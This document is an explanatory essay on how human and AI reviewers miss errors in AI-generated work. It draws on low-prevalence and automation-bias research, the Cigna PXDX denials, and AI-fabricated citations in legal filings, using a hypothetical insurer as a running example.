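Most planted-error studies contain far more errors than normal work does. This matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* by varying how often images contained a target. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

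How often each particular target appears also seems to matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So an insurer's reviewers might get good at catching the AI's usual mistakes and still miss an unusual one.

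*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets are rare, people want more evidence before they report one, but rarity has no consistent effect on their sensitivity. The shift in how much evidence people want was large (1.8 standard deviations), and the analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and baggage screeners.

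Better AI can therefore lower its reviewers' detection rate. Suppose the insurer's AI improves, so that the number of reports with a serious error falls from 500 to 300 out of 10,000. If the reviewers still catch 70%, 90 errors remain. But if they come to expect good reports and catch only 50%, 150 errors remain, as many as before the improvement.

The effect may be smaller in an office than in a laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and an insurer's reviewers rarely get such feedback. Without feedback, the effect disappeared in some tasks and reversed in others, where people began to count more borderline cases as the thing they were looking for. A reviewer who rarely sees a serious error might start treating trivial ones as serious. Caruso and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, which would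 make the published effects too large. All of their studies involved visual search, so applying the results to reading reports is an extrapolation.

Some misses may have simpler causes. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their previous response. This suggests that they sometimes press the usual button out of habit and realise a moment later. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of trials and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. A button that lets reviewers take back their last approval could help if the problem is habit, but shorter sessions might help more if it is attention.

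The effect has been hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier project tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback. The higher detection rate carried over to the ordinary trials, but the bursts also increased false alarms. An insurer could do something similar by slipping batches of reports with planted errors into the reviewers' work and telling them afterwards what they had missed. This would also measure their detection rate.

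### When a full check makes things worse

Reviewers fix a share e·s of all the reports and spoil a share (1 − e)f. The full check therefore leaves more errors than it found whenever

(1 − e)f > e·s

Solving for e gives a break-even error rate of f/(s + f). If reviewers catch 70% of errors and spoil 2% of correct reports, this rate is 0.02/0.72, or about 2.8%. When 5% of reports are wrong before the check, the check reduces the error rate to 3.4%. When only 1% are wrong, the same reviewers raise it to about 2.3%, because in every 10,000 reports they fix 70 and spoil 198.

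This calculation keeps the reviewers' behaviour fixed while the AI improves, but the low-prevalence effect suggests that they would become more reluctant to flag reports. Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of the effect. In its simplest version, good and bad reports each have a bell-shaped distribution of "suspiciousness", and the reviewer flags anything above a threshold. If a reviewer with s = 0.7 and f = 0.02 raises the threshold until f drops to 0.005, s drops to about 0.5. The table shows how many of 10,000 reports would be wrong after each reviewer had read them all and changed every report they flagged.

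| Wrong reports before review | After the original reviewer (s = 0.7, f = 0.02) | After the more reluctant reviewer (s = 0.5, f = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 760 | 1,040 |
| 500 | 340 | 298 |
| 100 | 228 | about 100 |
| 10 | 203 | 55 |

With 100 wrong reports, the reluctant reviewer fixes 50 and spoils about 50 others, so the insurer has paid for 10,000 readings and still has about 100 wrong reports. The best threshold in this model would leave about 80 wrong reports, and a reviewer who used it would catch only 31% of the errors. Missing most errors can therefore be a sensible response to their rarity, if a spoiled report is as bad as a missed error. If a missed error is much worse, the insurer should want more suspicious reviewers, even though they would spoil more reports.

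The insurer can also have reviewers only mark doubtful passages, and have someone else check each one against the policy or the photographs before changing it. Most false alarms should then take up time without adding errors. But if the second person doesn't actually check the source, they will put the reviewer's mistakes into the text.

It is hard to say how often full checks do harm in practice, because researchers count missed errors much more often than spoiled work. An editor who rewrote correct reports as often as the inspectors in See's study rejected good parts would do great harm, but rejecting a part is easier than rewriting a report. An insurer can measure its own f by mixing reports it knows to be correct with those that contain planted errors, and counting how many of the correct ones its reviewers make worse.

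### Checks done by machine

AI reviewers don't get bored, but they still miss errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven that none of them found were all omissions. The best result is far above the 30% that Schroter and colleagues' reviewers caught, but the two studies used different papers and errors. Litvak also didn't count false alarms, so it isn't clear how much good work would have been spoiled by correcting everything the systems flagged.

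*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in AI judges checking clinical notes. It compared flawed notes with clean versions of the same notes and measured how often a judge scored the flawed version lower, counting ties as half. Eight judge designs did so 79–94% of the time when content had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when something was missing, where guessing would give 50%.

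A different method first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. In ten cases where this method disagreed with the best of the eight designs, a physician on the team, who didn't know which method had given which answer, agreed with the list method every time. But when it checked single notes with no clean version for comparison, it flagged only 20.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.1% of the clean ones. A human reviewer could likewise write down what a report should contain before reading it.

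A computer-checked proof gives a much stronger guarantee. Someone, often an AI, writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A program then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Unless the program has bugs, it catches every invalid step and rejects no valid one, so for these errors s = 1 and f = 0. The residual error rate is then zero whatever e is, no matter how many bad proofs the AI tried first or how rare the bad steps are.

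In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) announced a larger project, a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by Axiom Math's staff, produced the computer-checked version in 24 days. The work also exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

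People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Fermat's Last Theorem states that if n is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Suppose someone writing the formal version mistakenly required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2. No such number exists, so the statement would apply to no numbers, and the program would correctly accept a trivial proof of it, even though that proof wouldn't establish Fermat's theorem.

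A reader also needs to check the definitions in the statement and whether the proof assumes extra axioms. This is fairly easy for Fermat's theorem, because the statement involves little more than whole numbers and powers. The classification is harder, since it refers to 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, and a mistake in defining any of them could change the theorem's meaning. People can miss such mistakes, but they have far less to read than 15,000 pages, and several specialists can go through it slowly.

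The insurer could similarly have a program check some of its reports, confirming that the repair costs add up to the total and that the policy was in force on the day of the flood. A person would still need to make sure the rules are right, since Ahuja's automatic checks all passed despite a wrong answer in the key. And no program can prove from the axioms that the water in the kitchen came from a burst pipe rather than a slow leak that the owner had ignored for months.

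## Why do reviewers accept wrong AI answers?

People who see an automated answer often follow it when it is wrong or overlook problems it doesn't mention, which psychologists call automation bias. An insurer's reviewer always sees such an answer, because the report is itself the AI's account of what happened and what the policy covers. In most planted-error studies, people look for mistakes without a suggested answer.

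*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition from Mosier and colleagues, which covers two kinds of error. An error of commission is following a wrong suggestion. An error of omission is failing to notice a problem because the system didn't flag it. Suppose the AI's report on the flooded kitchen wrongly states that the policy excludes burst pipes. A handler who has the policy to hand but accepts the exclusion makes an error of commission. A handler who misses old mould in the photographs because the report doesn't mention it makes an error of omission.

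Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) observed two kinds of error in a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, while others watched the instruments unaided. Participants with the computer tended to miss events that it failed to announce, and they did worse at monitoring than those without it. They also followed some of its wrong recommendations, even though these contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right.

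### How far detection falls

The best-known medical experiment, reported in *Automation bias in mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), predates current AI models. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

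These falls may overstate the harm, because the right suggestions probably helped the radiologists somewhat. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use produce, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. These differences could bias the result in either direction, because radiologists who see so many wrong suggestions have more reason to become suspicious, but they have less reason to take care when no patient is at risk.

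Experience may protect some people better than Dratsch and colleagues' results suggest. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without the AI. With so few readers, though, one expert who was unusually resistant to the AI's suggestions could make a large difference.

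Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) that bears on errors of omission. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Their gaze patterns changed only when the prompts were wrong, so the misses seem to involve where readers look as well as what they conclude.

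If detection by the insurer's reviewers fell in the same proportion, s would drop from 0.7 to about 0.4. They would then correct 200 of the 500 bad reports, and 300 would go out instead of 150. The residual error rate would double to 3%, even though someone would still read every report.

The effect can also be milder. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI advice about infectious diseases, cites a study in which a computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from electrocardiograms. Clinicians overruled most of the misdiagnoses but accepted about a quarter, and 10% of the misdiagnoses led to unnecessary drug treatment.

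Modern language models can give a whole argument for a diagnosis instead of a single rating. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested such advice on 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

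Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the harm was confined to those cases, the effect in them was about twice as large. Physicians given the flawed set also made the correct first-choice diagnosis less often, by an adjusted 18.3 percentage points. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

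Every participant in this trial had received the training. As Sánchez points out, without an untrained group we can tell that the training didn't prevent the harm, but not whether it reduced it.

### Effort, anchoring and trust

One explanation is that people use the automated answer to save effort. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think through everything they have. A reviewer who does this isn't necessarily lazy, because serious errors can be rare. When 5% of reports contain one, a reviewer has to read 20 on average to find it, and when 1% do, 100. Dell’Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* includes a formal model in which people gain less by paying attention as the AI gets better, so a better AI can produce a worse combined result.

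People may accept a computer's advice to save effort even when they have attention to spare. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), participants prescribed drugs with a computer that sometimes gave wrong advice. Neither interruptions nor more complex cases significantly changed the number of omission or commission errors. If people made these errors only because they ran short of attention, both should have led to more of them.

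Another explanation is anchoring, in which people start from the answer they have seen and don't move far enough from it. They may work hard but look mainly for evidence that fits. A handler who reads that the water came from a burst pipe might check the photographs, see soaked plaster under the sink and feel satisfied, although a slow leak would have soaked the plaster too. Anchoring differs from saving effort because a handler told to spend longer on each report might only find more evidence for the same conclusion.

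People also learn to trust a system that has usually been right. Dratsch and colleagues relied on this when they made the first ten suggestions in their study correct.

Such trust can be reasonable. In-Mind asks about doctors who are right in 80% of cases and use an AI that is right in 90%. If there are only two possible diagnoses and the doctors' mistakes are independent of the AI's, the AI is right and the doctor wrong in 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, of cases. The doctor is right and the AI wrong in 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. So when they disagree, the AI is right 18 times out of 26, or about 69% of the time.

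A doctor who knows nothing else about a disagreement does best by siding with the AI. But a doctor who always does so never corrects an AI error, so s = 0 and the review adds nothing. An overall impression of who is more accurate doesn't identify the 8% of cases, so to improve on the AI the doctor needs some other sign, such as being unusually sure of the diagnosis or spotting something the AI couldn't have known.

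### When the AI stops deserving trust

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a trusted system gets worse. They recruited 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians, although 37.5% were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but in the experiment it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten.

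Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Even in the first block, they would have done better by accepting every AI answer. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right exactly when they overruled it. The 58% therefore measures s directly, and guessing at random would have averaged 50%.

In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, to give participants another sign that something had gone wrong. The mismatched pictures don't seem to explain the fall, though they might have made the task harder. Half of the participants classified each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and the accuracy of these initial classifications did not decline significantly over the four blocks.

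Only 12.5% of participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes in the system. Participants who classified first lost confidence in their own initial judgements faster than they lost trust in the AI, even though those judgements were about as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who kept disagreeing with a supposedly excellent system began to doubt themselves instead of the system.

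Every participant saw the blocks in the same order, so fatigue may have contributed to the result. The decline was also much steeper than most real faults would be, which makes the result more worrying. If most reviewers don't notice an AI going from 90% right to 0% right, the insurer can't expect them to notice when a software update raises the share of bad reports from 5% to 8%. A fresh spot check by careful readers would be more likely to catch the change.

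### Does wrong advice from a colleague mislead just as much?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong advice from colleagues misleads doctors too, so the experiments may not show anything peculiar to AI. Comparing AI advice with no advice can't show whether the effect is specific to AI. To test that, researchers need to give people identical wrong advice and vary only its stated source.

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues asked 265 physicians, 138 of them radiologists and the rest specialists in internal or emergency medicine, to diagnose eight chest X-rays each. The physicians received written advice with every X-ray, and the advice was wrong for two of the X-rays. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

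Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy, whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI; the label made no significant difference. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both of the cases that came with wrong advice. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it about as often. An insurer therefore can't assume that reviewers who say they distrust AI will catch more of its mistakes. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues think the advice may have anchored the physicians and led them to look for features that confirmed it.

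A larger experiment found that the label sometimes matters. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already graded 5 out of 10, with a list of which of its five answers were correct. The grade was too harsh in one version, where four correct answers deserved an 8, and too lenient in the other, where one correct answer deserved a 2. The researchers randomly labelled the 5 as a colleague's grade or an AI's, and asked the teachers to give their own.

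When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.59 points from it if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the AI label put their grades 0.30 points further from the fair grade, which is 22% of the gap under the human label. When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.63 points closer to the fair grade to 0.41 points further away. A combined analysis did find that the label's effect depended on whether the 5 was too harsh or too lenient.

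The cause of this asymmetry is unclear. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect on harsh grades to teachers' beliefs about the AI's ability. But the teachers answered the questions about ability after grading, and on average they rated the AI as less able than a colleague.

This result only partly contradicts the objection. A teacher who kept the harsh 5 would have been 3 points below the fair grade. The average teacher was off by nearly half that much when the 5 was labelled as a colleague's grade, and by slightly more than half when it was labelled as an AI's. So most of the remaining error occurred with either label, even though the teachers could have worked out the fair grade by counting the correct answers. Since no teacher graded the exercise without seeing a 5, we can't tell how much of that error the suggested grade caused.

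Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu therefore seem to be largely right that people are susceptible to wrong advice whatever its source, though labeling it as AI advice can make them somewhat more so. Hiding from the insurer's reviewers that an AI wrote the reports would probably do little good. But Gaube, Suresh and colleagues note that physicians typically ask a colleague for advice after looking at the case themselves, whereas an AI may offer its answer before they have looked. An AI can also repeat one mistake in hundreds of reports, while a hundred colleagues would make more varied mistakes.

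### Deciding before seeing the answer

If anchoring is the problem, reviewers should do better when they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues tested this in the heart-sound trial. Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before classifying the recording. The other half classified it first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer brought no overall benefit. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, people who decided first scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI first. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that deciding first does harm. People who had already heard an abnormal heart sound and reported it still changed their answer when the AI disagreed.

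Radiographers also changed their answers in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), where participants interpreted X-rays before and after seeing AI feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). These losses are much smaller than those Dratsch and colleagues found, but deciding first may not be the reason, because nobody in this comparison saw the AI feedback first.

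Deciding first would also be expensive for the insurer, because a handler would have to study the claim before opening the report, and that is much of the work the AI was supposed to save. But the insurer could have handlers decide first on a sample of claims, then compare their first and final answers to count how often they abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's. Blinded second reading prevents this by never showing the second reader the AI's answer.

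### Warnings and accuracy cues

Warning people that the AI makes mistakes takes much less effort. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such warnings in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants classified images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI advised them on 60 images and was wrong on ten, always on images with the same mixture of cells. The task was easy enough for people to do well without the AI.

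In the first experiment, participants who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy made errors on 29% of the images where its recommendation was wrong. The error rate was 20% for those who had read that 80% of its recommendations were correct, and 13% for those who had read that 20% were wrong. Only the difference between 29% and 13% was statistically clear, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted images. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make errors reduced the rate from about 30% to 17%.

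The third experiment repeated the general warning and added a group who worked without the AI. This time the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Warned participants made errors on 32% of the images the AI got wrong, and unwarned participants on 35%. The group without the AI made errors on only 4% of such images. The AI's advice therefore cut the detection rate, s, from 96% to about two-thirds, and the warning recovered almost none of the loss.

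The warning did seem to help once the AI was off. When participants then classified more images alone, those who had used the AI without a warning still made its characteristic mistake 24% of the time, compared with 15% for those who had read the warning and 6% for those who had never used the AI. This suggests that people can learn an AI's mistakes and repeat them in their own work. If the insurer's most experienced reviewers also read the reports for its spot checks, they may have come to see some of the AI's regular mistakes as correct.

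Instruction has worked better in some other settings. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, describes a flight simulation in which participants did better after researchers explained automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system's output. In the same experiment, crews were just as prone to the bias as people working alone. In another flight simulation, researchers found that making people responsible for their accuracy can reduce the bias, although a reviewer's workload and incentives may counteract this effect.

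Qazi and colleagues have since tested accuracy cues, which give physicians information about how reliable the AI's advice is. In their June 2026 trial with 72 physicians, the cues produced a gain of 7.6 percentage points, roughly half of the 14 points that physicians lost to wrong advice in the earlier trial. The two trials had different physicians, so the cues may not undo half of the harm.

A single figure for the AI's overall accuracy probably isn't enough. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, participants who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated afterwards that it was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, but they followed its mistakes the most. To raise s, a cue has to differ between right and wrong answers. The AI's stated confidence could be such a cue, but Ahuja found that it distinguished right elements from wrong ones only slightly better than guessing.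 A wrong report with a high confidence score could be even harder to catch than one with no score.

### Explanations

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI is easier to check when it explains itself, as many people hope. In a field experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations and made 3,002 decisions. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with a written rationale.

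Evaluators who had AI recommendations were 19% more likely to decide in line with them, especially when the AI recommended rejection. They also did better than evaluators who worked alone, whether or not they saw the AI's explanations, so following the recommendations was often a good idea. But according to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, evaluators who saw explanations made worse decisions than those who saw only recommendations. The explanations persuaded them to reject promising projects that an expert panel had approved. The panel's decisions are a matter of judgement, so some of these rejections may be reasonable disagreements rather than errors.

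The effect of an explanation can also depend on who reads it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which AI explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If both figures are changes from the same starting point, explanations help laypeople overall when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. The insurer's AI is right 95% of the time, so its explanations would seem to help overall.

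But a reviewer's job is different from a diagnostician's. The 9,500 good reports are already right, so a persuasive explanation can help there only by stopping reviewers from introducing errors. On the 500 bad reports, it lowers the detection rate. An explanation can therefore raise people's average accuracy and still make them worse at catching errors.

Physicians in the Columbia study kept their accuracy even when the AI gave a convincing rationale for a wrong answer. This is hard to reconcile with Qazi and colleagues' trial, in which physicians with AI training did much worse after wrong advice. The Columbia physicians may have known more about their cases, which would also fit the results for experienced aneurysm readers, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

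Some explanations describe how a system works rather than why a particular answer is right. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), an automated aid recommended manoeuvres, and some participants were given more information about how it worked. They followed 60.6% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 51.3% for the other participants, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants as a whole followed wrong recommendations less often than right ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart, but the extra information didn't measurably improve it.

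Sánchez suggests that whether reviewers accept wrong answers depends on how easily they can check them. A radiologist needs only a few seconds to inspect a region the AI has marked, whereas checking a fluent diagnosis takes much of the reasoning needed to reach one. Sánchez presents this as an untested hypothesis, but the insurer could easily try it. The AI could give the number of the exclusion clause instead of a paragraph on why the policy excludes the kitchen claim, so the handler would have to read the clause in the policy. That should help the handler catch errors of commission, such as an exclusion that doesn't exist. It wouldn't help with the mould that the report never mentioned, because there would be no reference to look up.

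## When does professional review become a rubber stamp?

Professional review becomes a rubber stamp when reviewers approve work as a formality, without any examination that could change the result. This differs from automation bias, where the reviewer could have found the error by checking properly, because these reviewers have no chance to check or no reason to. They may be experts who would spot the mistake at once if they opened the file, so warning them about automation bias would do little good. The causes usually lie in how an organisation sets up the work, including how much time it allows, what it shows reviewers and how it treats those who say no.

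### Minutes per item

If the insurer asks a handler to approve 200 reports in a seven-hour day, the handler has 2.1 minutes for each. Reading a 1,000-word report at 250 words a minute takes four minutes, so the handler has time to read only about half of it and no time to open the policy or the photographs. Some errors, such as a wrong cause of damage, may show up only when the report is compared with the photographs, and even a skilled handler would catch almost none of them.

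*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the general constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time needed to review one item properly, and C is the reviewers' total time. At 15 minutes each, the insurer's 10,000 reports need 2,500 hours. If its reviewers have only 500 hours, they can review a fifth of the reports properly, or they can spend three minutes on each and the insurer can still say that staff reviewed them all.

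Professionals seem to become more lenient when they have less time. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Promotion presumably doesn't make examiners less able, so the reduced time is the most likely explanation.

Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the volume of work keeps growing. In Naito's model, if the reviewing load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the shortfall in capacity by 2.6 years. The 30% is only an example, and the model is meant for places where anyone can submit work, such as courts and patent offices. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the November total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. An insurer's workload is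 easier to plan for because it depends more on how much damage occurs, such as from kitchen floods.

### Batch denials at Cigna

In March 2023, ProPublica described how doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, signed off on refusals to pay claims flagged by PXDX, a system much older than current AI. PXDX compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for that diagnosis, and sends mismatches to a company doctor to reject. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

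According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that denying 50 claims took ten seconds.

Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but the number of claims alone left little time for each one. An internal spreadsheet showed that one medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if the director had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, they would have had less than ten seconds per claim on average.

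The computer had already confirmed that the diagnosis wasn't on a list, a check that a doctor may be able to do in ten seconds. Deciding whether a patient needs a test takes judgement and some knowledge of the patient. Former employees said the doctors didn't see patient records, so extra time alone wouldn't have helped them much.

One of the rejected claims was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When the patient appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test justified.

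Cigna's doctors also had little incentive to review claims more carefully. They received monthly scorecards showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared. The former executive who developed the system said that reviewing a small claim individually could cost more than paying it. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so most wrong denials would go unchallenged.

A later ProPublica article reports appeal figures for a different part of Cigna's business, its Medicare Advantage plans for older Americans. Patients appealed about a fifth of refusals to authorise a procedure, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded, so about 16% of all refusals were overturned. The 80% rate may not hold for the refusals that patients didn't appeal, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

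The litigation that followed has established little about how the doctors worked. Patients sued in California in 2023, alleging that the doctors' review was superficial. The *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), written by both sides, summarises a March 2025 ruling in which the judge dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits. By Cigna's account, the judge dismissed it because the patients couldn't point to anything in their health plans that required coverage or prohibited a system like PXDX. The judge also removed half of the original plaintiffs for lack of standing.

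Two claims survived a motion to dismiss, which tests whether the allegations could support a legal claim if they were true. One alleges that Cigna breached its duties to plan members, and the other was brought under California's unfair competition law. In the same document, Cigna's lawyers write that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (August 2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and lawyers were still questioning its witnesses. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027.

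Reviewers can also have the time and the file but lack the authority to refuse. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva argues that nobody will stop a process if the company penalises them for it. Formal authority may not be enough. eDiscovery Today's *Human in the Loop Is Not Enough to Ensure Success* describes a lawyer who is allowed to reject the AI's work but whose performance rating depends on how quickly they process approvals, so each rejection lowers it.

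### Signed work with invented sources

Anyone with access to a legal database can check in a few minutes whether a cited court case exists. If a professional signs a document that cites an invented case, the most likely explanation is that nobody looked it up.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, collects court decisions about filings that rely on material an AI made up. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that his database held 1,812 cases in July 2026 and 2,334 by late November. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a case generally qualifies only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. The database therefore leaves out fabrications that no judge noticed.

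Most of these cases don't involve professional review. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers still grew quickly, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Charlotin has recently logged fewer new cases, with 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He largely attributes the decline to better AI models, but it could also mean that the remaining errors are subtler and judges miss more of them.

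Some lawyers sign work they had almost no time to read. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which three lawyers were responsible for a brief that cited invented authorities. One was local counsel, who typically files papers for lawyers based elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that all three had broken professional conduct rules but fined only the other two.

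Review has also failed at a large law firm with strict rules. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) apologised to a New York bankruptcy court for AI fabrications in an emergency motion. The firm required its lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and in that training it told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". They also had to check every AI-supplied citation independently, and the firm had a separate process for reviewing citations. The firm told the court that its lawyers hadn't followed the AI policy and that the citation review had missed the errors, which another law firm pointed out.

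Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) counts roughly 40 corrections to errors such as wrong page numbers and quotations that didn't appear in the cited cases. Some of the errors were ordinary human mistakes. The firm didn't tell the court whether someone had checked the citations against the cases and missed the errors, or had approved them without checking. Above the Law suspects that lawyers edit more lightly when AI has drafted the text, which would be closer to automation bias than to rubber-stamping.

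Deloitte's Australian firm admitted more plainly that its review had failed. The government had paid Deloitte to examine the IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte's report cited academic papers that don't exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment, and the firm agreed to a partial refund (Paoli, 2025). In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

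The client hadn't caught the errors either. Emails from Rishniw, a senior official at the employment department, show that the department demanded answers after a media enquiry about an academic's concerns. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the department published the corrected version in October 2025 and replaced it with a further corrected one in February 2026. Fortune (2025) describes a similar problem with a Deloitte report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador.

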